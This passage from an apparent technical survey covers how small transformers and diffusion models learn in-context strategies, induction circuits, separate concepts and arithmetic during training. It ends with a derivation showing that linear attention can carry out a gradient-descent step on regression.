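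If the conflict comes from shared parts, another remedy is to separate them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, examined the vector that Omniglot models compute for the query. In models with good in-weights learning, these vectors formed a clear cluster for each character and hardly changed with the labels in the context. In models with good in-context learning, the vectors changed with those labels but did not separate the characters well. They then built a network that encodes the context and the query separately and combines the results only at the end. This network kept both abilities across a range of training conditions, including some in which a standard transformer kept only one.

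They also found that the effect of a standard model's size on this balance depends on which part grows. Twelve transformer layers gave better in-context learning than four, with slightly weaker in-weights learning. A larger image encoder nearly eliminated in-context learning, even though the researchers compressed its output to the original size before it reached the transformer. They argue that once the representation of a single image is rich enough to identify its label, the model gains little from using the other images. Singh and colleagues found no clear effect of depth in 2023, but they trained for far longer and looked mainly at how in-context learning fades, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

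## Training experiments: the order in which strategies and circuits form

In the labelled-character task, a network can copy a label from the context, recall one from its weights, or combine the two. Sequences from Markov chains allow more strategies, each with an exact formula for its predictions. Researchers can therefore compare a network's predictions with every formula throughout training and see the order in which the strategies appear.

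### Counting symbols and counting pairs

A *Markov chain* produces a sequence in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. A table of *transition probabilities* describes the chain, with one row for each current symbol that lists the probability of every possible next symbol. In the Markov-chain task, researchers draw tables at random, generate sequences from them and train a transformer to predict each next symbol from the preceding ones, without giving it the table.

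Suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B A. A network that counts single symbols and ignores their order gives A a probability of 4/7 of coming next, because four of the seven symbols are A. A network that counts pairs uses only the symbols that followed the earlier As, which were B, C and B, so it gives B a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3. The single-symbol counts favour A, although A has never followed A in this sequence. Pair counts are the right statistic here because the probability of each symbol in the chain depends on the symbol before it.

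With so few pairs the raw fractions are too confident, since they rule out a second A altogether. If all possible rows are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds one to every count, much as in the urn example:

$$P(\text{next} = j \mid \text{current} = i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ is the number of times any symbol has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of symbols. For the sequence above this gives 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for A.

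### From uniform guesses to pair counts

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on Markov chains with two or three symbols. Every sequence came from a new transition table, so the networks could not memorize one. At first the networks gave every symbol the same probability, but they soon learned to predict from single-symbol counts. After a long plateau, the loss dropped rapidly again, almost to the lowest possible value, as they switched to pair counts.

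By the end of training, the two layers formed an induction circuit. It averages over all the symbols that followed earlier copies of the current one, instead of copying just one of them. Edelman and colleagues call this circuit a *statistical induction head*. One-layer networks never showed the second drop.

Edelman and colleagues tested whether the single-symbol stage helps networks learn pair counts or delays them. They trained networks on chains for which single-symbol counts predict no better than uniform guessing. These networks learned pair counts much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The single-symbol strategy therefore probably delays pair counting in this task. In the coopetition experiments, however, learning a rival strategy helped copying to appear because it built a layer that both strategies could use.

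The order extends to longer patterns. When each symbol depended on the two before it, networks with three heads per layer predicted first from single-symbol counts, then from pair counts and finally from triple counts, with a plateau at each stage. Networks with one head per layer did no better than predicting from pair counts.

### Four strategies for a fixed set of chains

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, made memorizing possible by fixing the set of tables before training. They used between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten symbols, and generated every training sequence from one of them. A network trained this way can behave like the memorizing predictor, which infers which training chain produced the sequence, or like the generalizing predictor, which estimates the table from the sequence alone. Either approach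 can use single-symbol or pair counts, so there are four possible strategies.

The two memorizing strategies give each training chain $i$ a weight $p_i$ according to how well it fits the symbols $x_1, x_2, \dots$ seen so far:

$$p_i^{\text{single}} \propto \prod_j \pi^{(i)}(x_j), \qquad p_i^{\text{pair}} \propto \prod_j T^{(i)}(x_{j-1} \to x_j).$$

Here $T^{(i)}$ is the chain's table, and $\pi^{(i)}$ lists how often each symbol occurs in the long run. Both strategies then use the weights to average the current symbol's rows from all the stored tables.

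Suppose the training set has just two chains. In the first, A leads to B or C with equal probability, and B and C always lead to A. In the second, the next symbol is A with probability 1/2, B with 1/4 and C with 1/4, whatever the current symbol is. Both chains produce half As, a quarter Bs and a quarter Cs in the long run, so they can't be distinguished by counting single symbols. After A B A C A B A, the single-symbol strategy gives each chain a weight of 1/2 and predicts B with probability 0.375. The six transitions in the sequence have probability 1/8 under the first chain and 1/512 under the second, so the pair strategy gives the first chain a weight of 64/65 and predicts B with probability 0.496.

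Park and colleagues identified a network's strategy with two tests. They shuffled the sequence, which preserves single-symbol counts but not pair counts, and measured how much the predictions changed. They also gave the network sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training tables than to an equal number of fresh random tables. If the network generalizes, its predictions should be no closer to the training tables than to the fresh ones.

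With enough training, the networks came to rely on pair counts. They memorized when trained on few chains and generalized when trained on many. With an intermediate number, they first memorized, then generalized, then slowly went back to memorizing. With 128 chains, for example, predictions improved suddenly at about step 600 for both training chains and new ones, then gradually got worse for new chains only.

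The researchers could also describe a network's predictions almost perfectly as a weighted mixture of the four strategies. Weights fitted only on training chains predicted how well the network would do on new chains, including the later decline. This supports the explanation that transience occurs because pair memorizing has a lower loss on the training chains than pair generalizing, so continued training favours it even though it does worse on new chains.

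### The circuit behind each strategy

The mixture describes what a network predicts, but not how it computes the prediction. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the circuits in a similar network. The network has two layers, each with attention and an MLP, and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The chains have ten possible symbols, and the training sequences are up to 256 symbols long.

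The researchers treated the network as a set of connections between its parts, ablated one connection at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed. They then kept only the important connections and checked how well the reduced network worked. They found that each strategy had its own circuit.

| Strategy | What layer 1 does | What layer 2 does |
|---|---|---|
| Single-symbol generalizing | Attention averages all the symbols so far, and the MLP turns the average into a prediction | Nothing essential |
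| Single-symbol memorizing | Attention averages all the symbols so far, and the MLP combines the average with the current symbol | The MLP helps to retrieve the stored row |
| Pair generalizing | Attention fetches the previous symbol, and the MLP processes the pair | Attention selects the symbols that followed earlier copies of the current one and averages them |
| Pair memorizing | Attention fetches the previous symbol, and the MLP encodes the pair | Attention averages the codes of all the pairs, and the MLP retrieves the stored row |

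Pair generalizing uses the statistical induction head, with an MLP between the two attention steps. The pair-memorizing circuit was new. It has an encoder, a pooling step and a decoder:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

The encoder $\lambda$ turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors into a *task vector* $\varphi_n$, which indicates the chain that produced the sequence. The decoder $\psi$ combines the task vector with the current symbol $s_n$ to produce the probabilities $\hat\pi_n$ for the next symbol.

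This circuit needs the first MLP because the encoder has to be nonlinear. If the code for a pair were a vector for its first symbol plus a vector for its second, averaging the codes would preserve only single-symbol counts. The sequences A B A C A B A and A A A B B C A would then have the same task vector, although they contain very different pairs.

Gibson and colleagues tested this account with activation patching. They inserted the task vector from one chain's sequence while the network processed a sequence from another chain. The network then applied the first chain's transition probabilities to the current symbol of the second sequence. This is good evidence that the decoder identifies the chain from the task vector. The researchers also found, using a linear probe, that the vector represents which chain is likely rather than the pair counts.

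In networks trained on more chains (64 or 128), the connections in the table were not enough to recover good performance, although patching the task vector still had the same effect.

### The race that sets the lower threshold

All of these networks learned the single-symbol generalizing strategy first. The next strategy depended on the number of chains, $K$. Networks with $K$ below a threshold $K_1$ of about 94 moved to single-symbol memorizing and then gradually to pair memorizing, while those with $K$ above it switched abruptly to pair generalizing.

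The explanation is a race like that found by Nguyen and Reddy in a smaller network. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, but the time needed to form the induction circuit stays about the same. In Gibson and colleagues' account, the circuit that predicts better early on slows the other's learning, so a small early lead can determine the outcome even if the slower circuit would eventually have predicted better.

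Differences between seeds fit this account. The researchers trained 64 networks on 94 chains, changing only the seed. Some networks formed an induction circuit fairly early, almost none formed one later, and the rest still had none after 50,000 steps.

They tested this directly by changing how quickly the network learned each strategy. In one experiment, they made the first layer learn ten times more slowly to attend to the previous symbol, and the threshold roughly doubled. In another, they sped up memorization by telling the second MLP which chain had produced each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. Slowing the induction circuit is the cleaner test because it leaves the network's size and computations unchanged. Supplying the chain's identity also gives the network extra weights to learn, so it may change more than speed.

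A race can also explain a surprising result from Park and colleagues. When they made the residual stream four times as wide, the network needed 16 times as many chains before pair generalizing appeared. They concluded that the wider network memorizes faster, since it should be just as able to implement an induction circuit.

### The storage limit that sets the upper threshold

Winning the race does not make generalizing permanent. Just above $K_1$, the networks generalized for a while and then moved to pair memorizing, which has a lower training loss. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the appearance of pair generalizing until the training loss fell below the best value that any generalizing strategy can reach. That can happen only if the network has memorized something about its training chains. The time grew according to a power law:

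$$\Delta t \propto (K_2 - K)^{-2}, \qquad K_2 \approx 7000.$$

According to this formula, a network trained on 6,000 chains generalizes for four times as long as one trained on 5,000, because 6,000 is half as far from $K_2$. The time becomes infinite at $K_2$, so a network trained on more than $K_2$ chains should never return to memorizing.

$K_2$ is an extrapolation, because no finite experiment can show that something never happens. The researchers checked it by counting how many chains each network had memorized. Above about 256 chains, the networks memorized only some of them, and the share fell steadily as the number of chains grew. A straight line through these results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates differ, but both put the upper threshold far above the lower one.

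To find what limits memorizing, they built a small network containing only the encoder, the averaging step and the decoder. Adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed the number of chains at which memorizing stopped outperforming generalizing. Removing a hidden layer from the decoder reduced that number about tenfold, and lengthening the task vector increased it greatly. It therefore seems that recognizing a chain is relatively easy, while storing and retrieving thousands of transition tables is hard. The evidence for a storage limit is less direct than the evidence for the race because it comes mainly from this reduced network.

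Together the thresholds indicate that networks start to generalize because memorizing is too slow, and continue to do so only if they lack room to memorize. The threshold in the regression experiments resembles $K_2$ in that longer training above it moved the models towards the generalizing predictor.

The same small network could also generalize without an induction head, so a network's ability to learn new rules from its context does not prove that it contains an induction circuit. When the training chains were very diverse and the task vector had about 100 numbers or more, enough to hold a complete ten-by-ten table, the network learned to encode the transition statistics of new chains and predict from them.

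### Why an induction circuit forms suddenly

The switch to pair generalizing is abrupt, as is the appearance of copying in many other experiments. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) investigated why these changes are abrupt, training two-layer transformers without MLPs on 50 handwritten characters and five labels. Each sequence showed two labelled characters and a query matching one of them. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorizing which label belongs to which character did not help. The networks first learned to choose one of the two labels in the context, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

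A sudden change can come from several parts that improve smoothly but are useful only together. A simple model has three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose product should reach a target. Reduced from the vectors in the original to single numbers, its loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a^* b^* c^* - abc\right)^2.$$

The gradient for $a$ contains the factor $bc$. If $b$ and $c$ are both 0.1, that factor is 0.01, so $a$ barely changes, and the same holds for $b$ and $c$. Once all three have grown a little, each speeds up the growth of the others and the loss falls rapidly. If $b$ and $c$ start at their final values, $a$ converges smoothly, with no plateau.

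Singh and colleagues applied the same idea to a real network through *clamping*. From the first step of training, they forced chosen activations to behave as they would in a finished induction circuit, and let the rest of the network learn. The remaining part probably contained several interacting pieces if it still learned suddenly, and was probably a single piece if it learned smoothly. Clamping during training can show which parts were delaying the learning of others, which ablating a finished network cannot.

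The researchers used a network with only one active head in its second layer. Giving it a perfect attention pattern for the previous token barely changed the shape of the loss curve. Giving it the complete output of the first layer shortened the sudden change in loss from about 200,000 steps to about 75,000, but did not remove it. When they supplied everything needed to find the correct label, so that the network only had to learn to copy it, the loss fell smoothly. When they supplied copying instead, a short plateau and a rapid drop remained, so finding the label involved more than one part. From these experiments they identified three interacting parts: fetching the previous token in the first layer, matching the query with it in the second, and copying the label to the output.

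Changing the data showed that copying also affects when the sudden change happens, although earlier accounts had focused on the first two parts and treated copying as easy. Increasing the number of characters delayed the change by slowing matching, and hardly affected copying. Increasing the number of labels also delayed it, but by slowing copying, and matching took as long as before. This makes sense because more characters require finer comparisons and more labels give the head more outputs to reproduce. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might likewise delay induction heads in a language model, but they did not test this.

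The experiments also show that removing a single head can hide its contribution. In a network with all eight second-layer heads, the strongest head alone achieved 98% accuracy, but removing it reduced accuracy by only about 1% because the other heads could together do the same job. Each head could also learn the task alone, but more slowly, so extra heads seem to speed up learning even when the final network does not need them.

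In the Markov-chain task, Gibson and colleagues found that two weak correlations in the data start the formation of the induction circuit. Random chains are slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol they have just left, which encourages the first layer to attend to the previous symbol before an induction circuit exists to use the information. A second weak correlation encourages the matching step. When the researchers removed the first correlation by redrawing one symbol near the end of each sequence, then, as their equations predicted, attention to the previous symbol grew with the square of training time instead of in direct proportion to it. The sudden drop in loss therefore follows a long period of slow growth, during which the loss hardly changes.

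### How far a ten-symbol model can stand for a language model

Gibson and colleagues found the same four strategies after many changes to the network and the data, except in a one-layer network, which never learned to use pairs. The order and thresholds of the strategies are less stable. In Park and colleagues' experiments, a different way of encoding positions made single-symbol memorizing appear before either pair strategy. With two symbols instead of ten, the tables were so easy to memorize that pair generalizing almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. The researchers doubt that general claims about in-context learning can hold in every setting.

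Predictions of when circuits form transfer poorly even between small models. In Gibson and colleagues' theory, the time an induction circuit takes to form grows in proportion to $N/\log N$, where $N$ is the context length. Their simplified networks followed this law when they used ordinary gradient descent and predicted only the last symbol. With AdamW, an optimizer common in language-model training, and predictions at every position, the time hardly depended on $N$. The law also failed with rotary position encoding, which many language models use. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a different minimal task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* and found that the time grows with the square of the context length.

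In Edelman and colleagues' Markov-chain task, every sequence has its own rules, whereas documents in the same language share most of theirs. A language model can therefore reduce its loss early on by storing which words are common and which words usually follow others. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), the predictions of a small GPT-2 model trained with five different seeds first tracked the frequency of single tokens in the training data, then of pairs, and later of longer sequences, up to at least five tokens. This order resembles the one in the Markov-chain task, but the model stores these frequencies in its weights, so this is in-weights learning.

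In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia checkpoints on artificial text that reproduced only the single-token or only the token-pair frequencies of Pythia's training data. During training, the loss on this text fell, rose and then fell below its earlier low as the models began to use the context. The first fall presumably reflects frequencies stored in the weights, so learning from the context came later. However, the artificial text follows the same frequencies as ordinary text, so the models may have been recognizing the kind of text instead of counting tokens in the context.

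The parts of the induction circuit may also form in a different order. In a simplified version of Edelman and colleagues' network, the second layer learns the matching step before the first layer learns to look back one symbol. In the small language model that *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes, previous-token heads begin to form one stage before induction heads. This is likely because previous-token heads help to predict common phrases in text even without an induction circuit. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports that some heads had already begun to attend more to the previous token while the model was learning common three- and four-token sequences.

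The small models also differ from language models in vocabulary size. Ten symbols form only 100 ordered pairs, so a sequence of 256 symbols gives a rough estimate of the whole table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens forms 2.5 billion pairs, and a document contains only a tiny fraction of them, so a language model cannot estimate the whole table from its prompt. It can still use an induction circuit for the few pairs that recur, such as the two halves of a name. The small models are therefore better evidence about which circuits can exist and why they compete than about when a language model will form them or how many tasks it needs.

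## Training experiments: how separate concepts are learned

The symbols in the Markov-chain experiments have no properties, so those experiments cannot show how a model learns concepts such as colour and size, or learns to combine them. To study this, researchers need data in which they can vary each concept separately. Much of this work uses small image generators trained on toy pictures, because a shape's colour and size are easy to control and to check in the output. The results suggest what to look for in language models, but they are not direct evidence of how language models learn.

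### A space with one axis per concept

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then generate a new image from pure noise. Each training image was 32 pixels wide and showed one circle. The model received numbers for the circle's colour and size instead of a text prompt. The training set contained large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. To draw one, the model had to combine what it had learned about colour and about size.

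A *concept space* has one axis for each independent factor in the data. Here the factors are colour and size, so the four kinds of circle are the corners of a square. At each checkpoint, the researchers asked the model for small blue circles, and a separate classifier scored the results. If the average probability was 0.2 for "blue" and 0.9 for "small", the checkpoint lay at 0.2 on the colour axis and 0.9 on the size axis. Joining these points shows the training run as a path through the space.

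The path depends on each concept's *concept signal*, which is how much the image changes when only that concept changes:

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|,$$

where $G$ is the process that turns a list of concept values $z$ into an image. The researchers varied the colour signal by changing the contrast between red and blue. With strong contrast, the average red was (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) in red, green and blue light and the average blue was (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). With weak contrast, they were (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). Confusing the two colours produces a squared error of 1.28 per pixel in the first case and 0.08 in the second, so the model has much more to gain from learning colour when the contrast is strong. As expected, a stronger signal made the model learn the concept in fewer steps, for both colour and size, and the concept with the stronger signal usually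 came first.

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, derived this order in a simpler task, where a network must output the same vector it receives. Each concept has its own axis, and each training cluster lies along one of them. In a one-layer linear network that starts with very small weights, the share of concept $k$ learned by time $t$ is approximately

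$$1 - e^{-a_k t}, \qquad a_k = v_k + \frac{\mu_k^2}{s},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the strength of the concept's signal, $v_k$ is the variance of the data along its axis and $s$ is the number of concepts. If the variance is small, doubling the signal makes learning about four times as fast. More varied examples also speed it up, so a weak but varied concept can overtake a strong one.

### Sudden turns and hidden capabilities

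When size had the stronger signal, requests for small blue circles at first produced small red ones. Park and colleagues call this *concept memorization*, because the model reproduces the training class that matches the request in the stronger concept. The path then turned sharply towards the small blue corner. Neither the loss nor the accuracy curve showed when the turn happened.

Yang and colleagues explain the detour with a two-layer linear network, in which concepts affect each other's learning. Early in training, weights that mix the strongest concept with the others grow, which can happen to move the output towards the new combination. As the strongest concept's own weight grows, it suppresses these mixing weights, and the output turns towards a training class. It turns back towards the new combination once the weaker concept's weight has grown. The error on the new combination therefore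 falls, rises and falls again, a pattern the researchers also found in diffusion models.

Park and colleagues suspected that at the turn the model could already control colour and size separately, although plain requests still failed. They tested this on checkpoints from five runs in two ways. One was to request a more extreme blue than any in the training data, which they call *overprompting*. The other was to change the vector $h$ into which the model converts the request:

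$$h' = h + \alpha\, h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\, h_{\text{large}}.$$

This intervention strengthens the part of the vector that stands for blue and weakens the part that stands for large. With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. Both interventions worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, when the path turned. A *hidden capability* is an ability that such interventions reveal before ordinary prompts do.

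Later training presumably connects the request to an ability the model already has. To test this, the researchers took the part of the final model that converts requests into vectors and put it into earlier checkpoints. In some runs, these checkpoints could draw small blue circles from about the same point in training as with the other interventions. In other runs they could not, so this explanation may not hold for every run.

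Incomplete descriptions widened the gap. In a version of the experiment with red and blue circles and triangles, the researchers removed the colour from some descriptions of red triangles. The more often they did this, the longer the model took to learn to draw blue triangles. When they always removed it, the model drew red triangles even when asked for blue ones. With half the descriptions incomplete, overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while plain requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

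Results on photographs of celebrities were less complete. A model trained without pictures of women in hats still could not produce them from plain requests after two million steps, but interventions could draw them out from about step 500,000. When the model was trained without pictures of smiling women, its learning path turned in a similar way, but it had not fully learned the combination by the end of training.

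### Why a combined skill can seem to appear suddenly

Performance on a task that requires several concepts can improve abruptly even if the model learns each concept gradually. Suppose a task requires four concepts, and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. At 50% per concept, it succeeds at the task $0.5^4 \approx 6\%$ of the time. At 70% it succeeds 24% of the time, and at 90% it succeeds 66% of the time. The first 20-point improvement in accuracy on each concept adds 18 points to the task's success rate, and the next adds 42.

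In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models to draw shapes of varying colour and size. The training set contained large red circles and three classes that each differed from them in one concept. The models first learned these classes, then combinations one change away from the nearest training class (at about epoch 20, where an epoch is one pass through the data), and finally small blue triangles, two changes away (at about epoch 40). The product of the accuracies for shape, size and colour rose suddenly, while their average rose smoothly. Colour accuracy was the last to improve, which delayed the rise in the product.

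They also give a simple formula. If a model has probability $p$ of acquiring each skill at every step and never loses one, the probability that it has all $n$ skills after $t$ steps is

$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$, one skill reaches a probability of 50% after 69 steps, four skills together after 183 and sixteen after 315. Abilities that require more skills therefore appear later and more abruptly, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills.

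This formula assumes that the skills are independent, but whether they are depends on the data. When Okawa and colleagues trained a model on data in which one property occurred only on triangles, it drew triangles whenever they requested that property. Fine-tuning on additional classes did not fix this and sometimes made the model forget what it had learned. Multiplication also cannot explain all of Park and colleagues' results, since they report that control over a single concept appears suddenly too. Researchers separately dispute how many sudden gains in language models come from the way the models are scored.

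### Stages in learning a hidden structure

Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, similarly broke accuracy into factors for a transformer with about two million weights. In their task, Alchemy, eight stones sit at the corners of a cube. Each stone has a colour, size, roundness and reward, and each potion turns one stone into a neighbouring one. The rules differ from game to game, and the researchers tested the model on games it had never seen, so it had to use in-context learning to work out the rules from examples.

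In one experiment, the context left out every example of one pair of opposite potions. The remaining examples describe two separate halves of the cube, and the model has to work out how they fit together. The correct stone is always in the half that does not contain the starting stone. Accuracy is then a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{in context}) \times P(\text{right half} \mid \text{in context}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{right half}).$$

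By about epoch 100, the model had learned to choose one of the eight stones in the context instead of any of the 108 possible stones. A random choice among eight is correct 12.5% of the time. Between epochs 100 and 240, it learned to choose the correct stone whenever it chose the correct half, but it still often chose the wrong half. It learned to choose the correct half later, between epochs 220 and 320.

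The rewards explain this seemingly backwards order. They follow the same pattern in every game, so they help the model identify the starting stone's neighbours. Each corner of a cube has three neighbours, and here only one is in the right half. That neighbour is the answer, but a model that picks among the three at random will usually pick the wrong half. When the researchers hid the starting stone's reward during testing, the checkpoints were consistently more accurate at choosing the right half than at finding the exact stone within it. The checkpoints could therefore also use the structure of the cube. This does not show how a model trained without rewards would learn, because training still included them.

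Saha and colleagues also varied the number of potions used in a row. When the context showed each potion's effect, the model learned to predict the result of five potions about as quickly as the result of two. When the model saw only sequences and had to infer the effect of one potion, longer sequences delayed learning considerably. The first result doesn't fit Okawa and colleagues' formula, perhaps because a longer sequence repeats the same skill instead of adding new ones. Saha and colleagues suggest that the simple cubic structure may explain why other studies found longer chains harder and theirs did not. They trained three seeds per setting, and under some training settings the model never reached the later stages.

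### Addition from the largest digit down

People add numbers from right to left because each digit depends on the carry from the column to its right. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, found that transformers learn the digits in the opposite order. They trained models with about ten million weights to add four numbers between 0 and 999. The prompts contained no worked examples, so the models had to store the procedure in their weights. The models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. When they had to write the units digit first, they learned the digits in the same order, but more slowly overall.

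The explanation is again how much signal the data provides. If one of the numbers starts with 9, the total is likely to be large, so this digit alone helps to predict the thousands digit of the answer. But if one number ends in 7 and the other last digits are random, every units digit in the answer remains equally likely. The 7 becomes informative only when the carry is known. If the units column carries 3, for example, its total is between 30 and 36, and a larger digit in one number makes a larger units digit in the answer more likely. In the notation of information theory,

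$$I(a_{\text{units}}; e_{\text{units}}) = 0, \qquad I(a_{\text{units}}; e_{\text{units}} \mid \text{carry}) > 0,$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $a$ is one of the numbers and $e$ is the answer. Zhao and colleagues propose that learning the higher digits leads the model to represent carries, which then makes the lower digits learnable.

To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The models then failed to learn most of the lower digits even after hundreds of thousands of steps. Random answers might have disrupted training in other ways, so the researchers also kept the correct answers but removed the thousands digit from the loss. The error on the lower digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing. In this experiment the models wrote the thousands digit last, so they could not have been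 reading it when they predicted the others. Training on that digit must have built something the models needed to predict the other digits, much as learning one strategy built a layer that another strategy shared in the coopetition experiments.

Skills can also interfere with each other. A model that compared pairs of four-digit numbers first learned to use the leading digit, then temporarily got worse at using it while learning when to answer "equal". Models that sorted numbers sometimes swapped digits between them, for example turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. These mixing errors occurred in 6.6% of cases when two digit positions implied opposite orders, and in 3.6% when they agreed.

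Models with 100 million weights and a fine-tuned Pythia model with a billion learned addition in the same order. The order differed for multiplying a long number by a single digit, which the models learned from both ends towards the middle. Zhao and colleagues measured only the models' outputs, so they did not confirm how the models represent carries. Studies of pretraining checkpoints can look directly for concepts inside a language model.

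### How strong an intervention may be

Whether a checkpoint has a hidden capability depends on which interventions are allowed, because a powerful enough intervention could supply the ability instead of revealing it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task if they may transform the network's activations in arbitrarily complex ways.

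They also showed the problem in practice, using sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. They trained a second network to find where the model encodes the order of the names, then used activation patching to swap that order between sentences. When the second network was complex enough, the answers changed exactly as expected, even in untrained Pythia models with random weights. The version with 410 million weights began to solve the task at about step 3,000. The method with a complex second network worked at almost every checkpoint from the start, while a linear method did not come close to working until the end of training. The choice of method can therefore determine when an ability seems to appear.

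One way to limit this problem is to measure how much information an intervention adds. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do this for fine-tuning with the quantity

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If a model guesses between two answers for five examples and is always right and certain afterwards, the total is 5 bits. If it guesses for 5,000 examples, the total is 5,000 bits. A small total suggests that fine-tuning elicited an ability the model already had, and a large one suggests that it taught a new one. The measure is not conclusive, because one example can sometimes settle a great deal, and a model may at first be learning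 only the format of the answers.

*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that eliciting an ability a language model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a comparable level. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

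Park and colleagues' two main interventions were weak by this standard. They tried four values each of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and choosing the best of the 16 combinations adds at most 4 bits of information. Choosing the best of five overprompts adds just over 2 bits. The same interventions failed before the turn, so they could not have supplied the ability by themselves. The result can still be described more modestly, as a model that responds too weakly to colour and needs a stronger request. The experiment with the final model's request converter is weaker evidence of a hidden capability, because it gave early checkpoints a component that had trained for thousands more steps.

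## Theory: equations for how gradient descent produces in-context learning

In the training experiments, researchers had to measure how long a plateau lasted and when copying appeared, but for a simple enough transformer they can derive such quantities from equations. Most of this theory uses linear regression, where each prompt has its own hidden vector $w$ and every answer is $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. Gradient descent trains the transformer's weights, and it may also describe how the trained transformer, with those weights fixed, uses the examples in a prompt.

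### One step of gradient descent in an attention layer

Suppose someone fits a linear model to the $n$ examples in a prompt by ordinary gradient descent on the squared error

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step with step size $\eta$ gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. For a new input, the fitted model then predicts

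$$\hat y = w_1 \cdot x_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}}).$$

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that an attention head can compute this sum. Their construction puts $x_i$ and $y_i$ together in one token and uses *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax and weights each position by the dot product of query and key. The head's queries and keys pick out the $x$ part of a token, and its values pick out the $y$ part. At the new input, the head multiplies each answer $y_i$ by $x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ and adds up the results, and the output matrix scales the total by $\eta/n$. The transformer's weights do not change, but its output is what a linear model would predict after one training step on the prompt.

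For example, let the hidden vector be $(2,-1)$ and the new input $(1,1)$, so the correct answer is 1. The prompt shows the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with answers 2 and $-1$. With a step size of 2, the head computes

$$\tfrac{2}{2}\,\big[\,2\cdot 1 + (-1)\cdot 1\,\big] = 1.$$

The same formula covers simple copying. If every word has its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, the match is 1 for an earlier copy of the current word and 0 for any other word. The head then adds up whatever followed the earlier copies, much as an induction head does. Von Oswald and colleagues see this as evidence that induction heads may be a special case of gradient descent. The reverse reading is also possible, because a single gradient step from zero is the same calculation as weighting earlier answers by their similarity to the new input. The two descriptions are therefore indistinguishable for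 one layer. They differ only over several steps, when each step corrects the errors left by the previous one.

### Preconditioning

One step can also go badly wrong. Keep the hidden vector, the step size and the new input, but let the prompt show $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with answers 2 and 1. The head now computes

$$\tfrac{2}{2}\,\big[\,2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 2\,\big] = 4,$$

although the correct answer is still 1. The two inputs overlap, so the sum counts their shared direction twice.

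*Preconditioning* fixes this by multiplying the gradient by a matrix that takes smaller steps in directions where the inputs vary a lot and larger steps where they vary little. The ideal matrix is the inverse of the average of $x_i x_i^{\top}$. For the second prompt, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & -2\\ -2 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.5\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\ -1\end{pmatrix},$$

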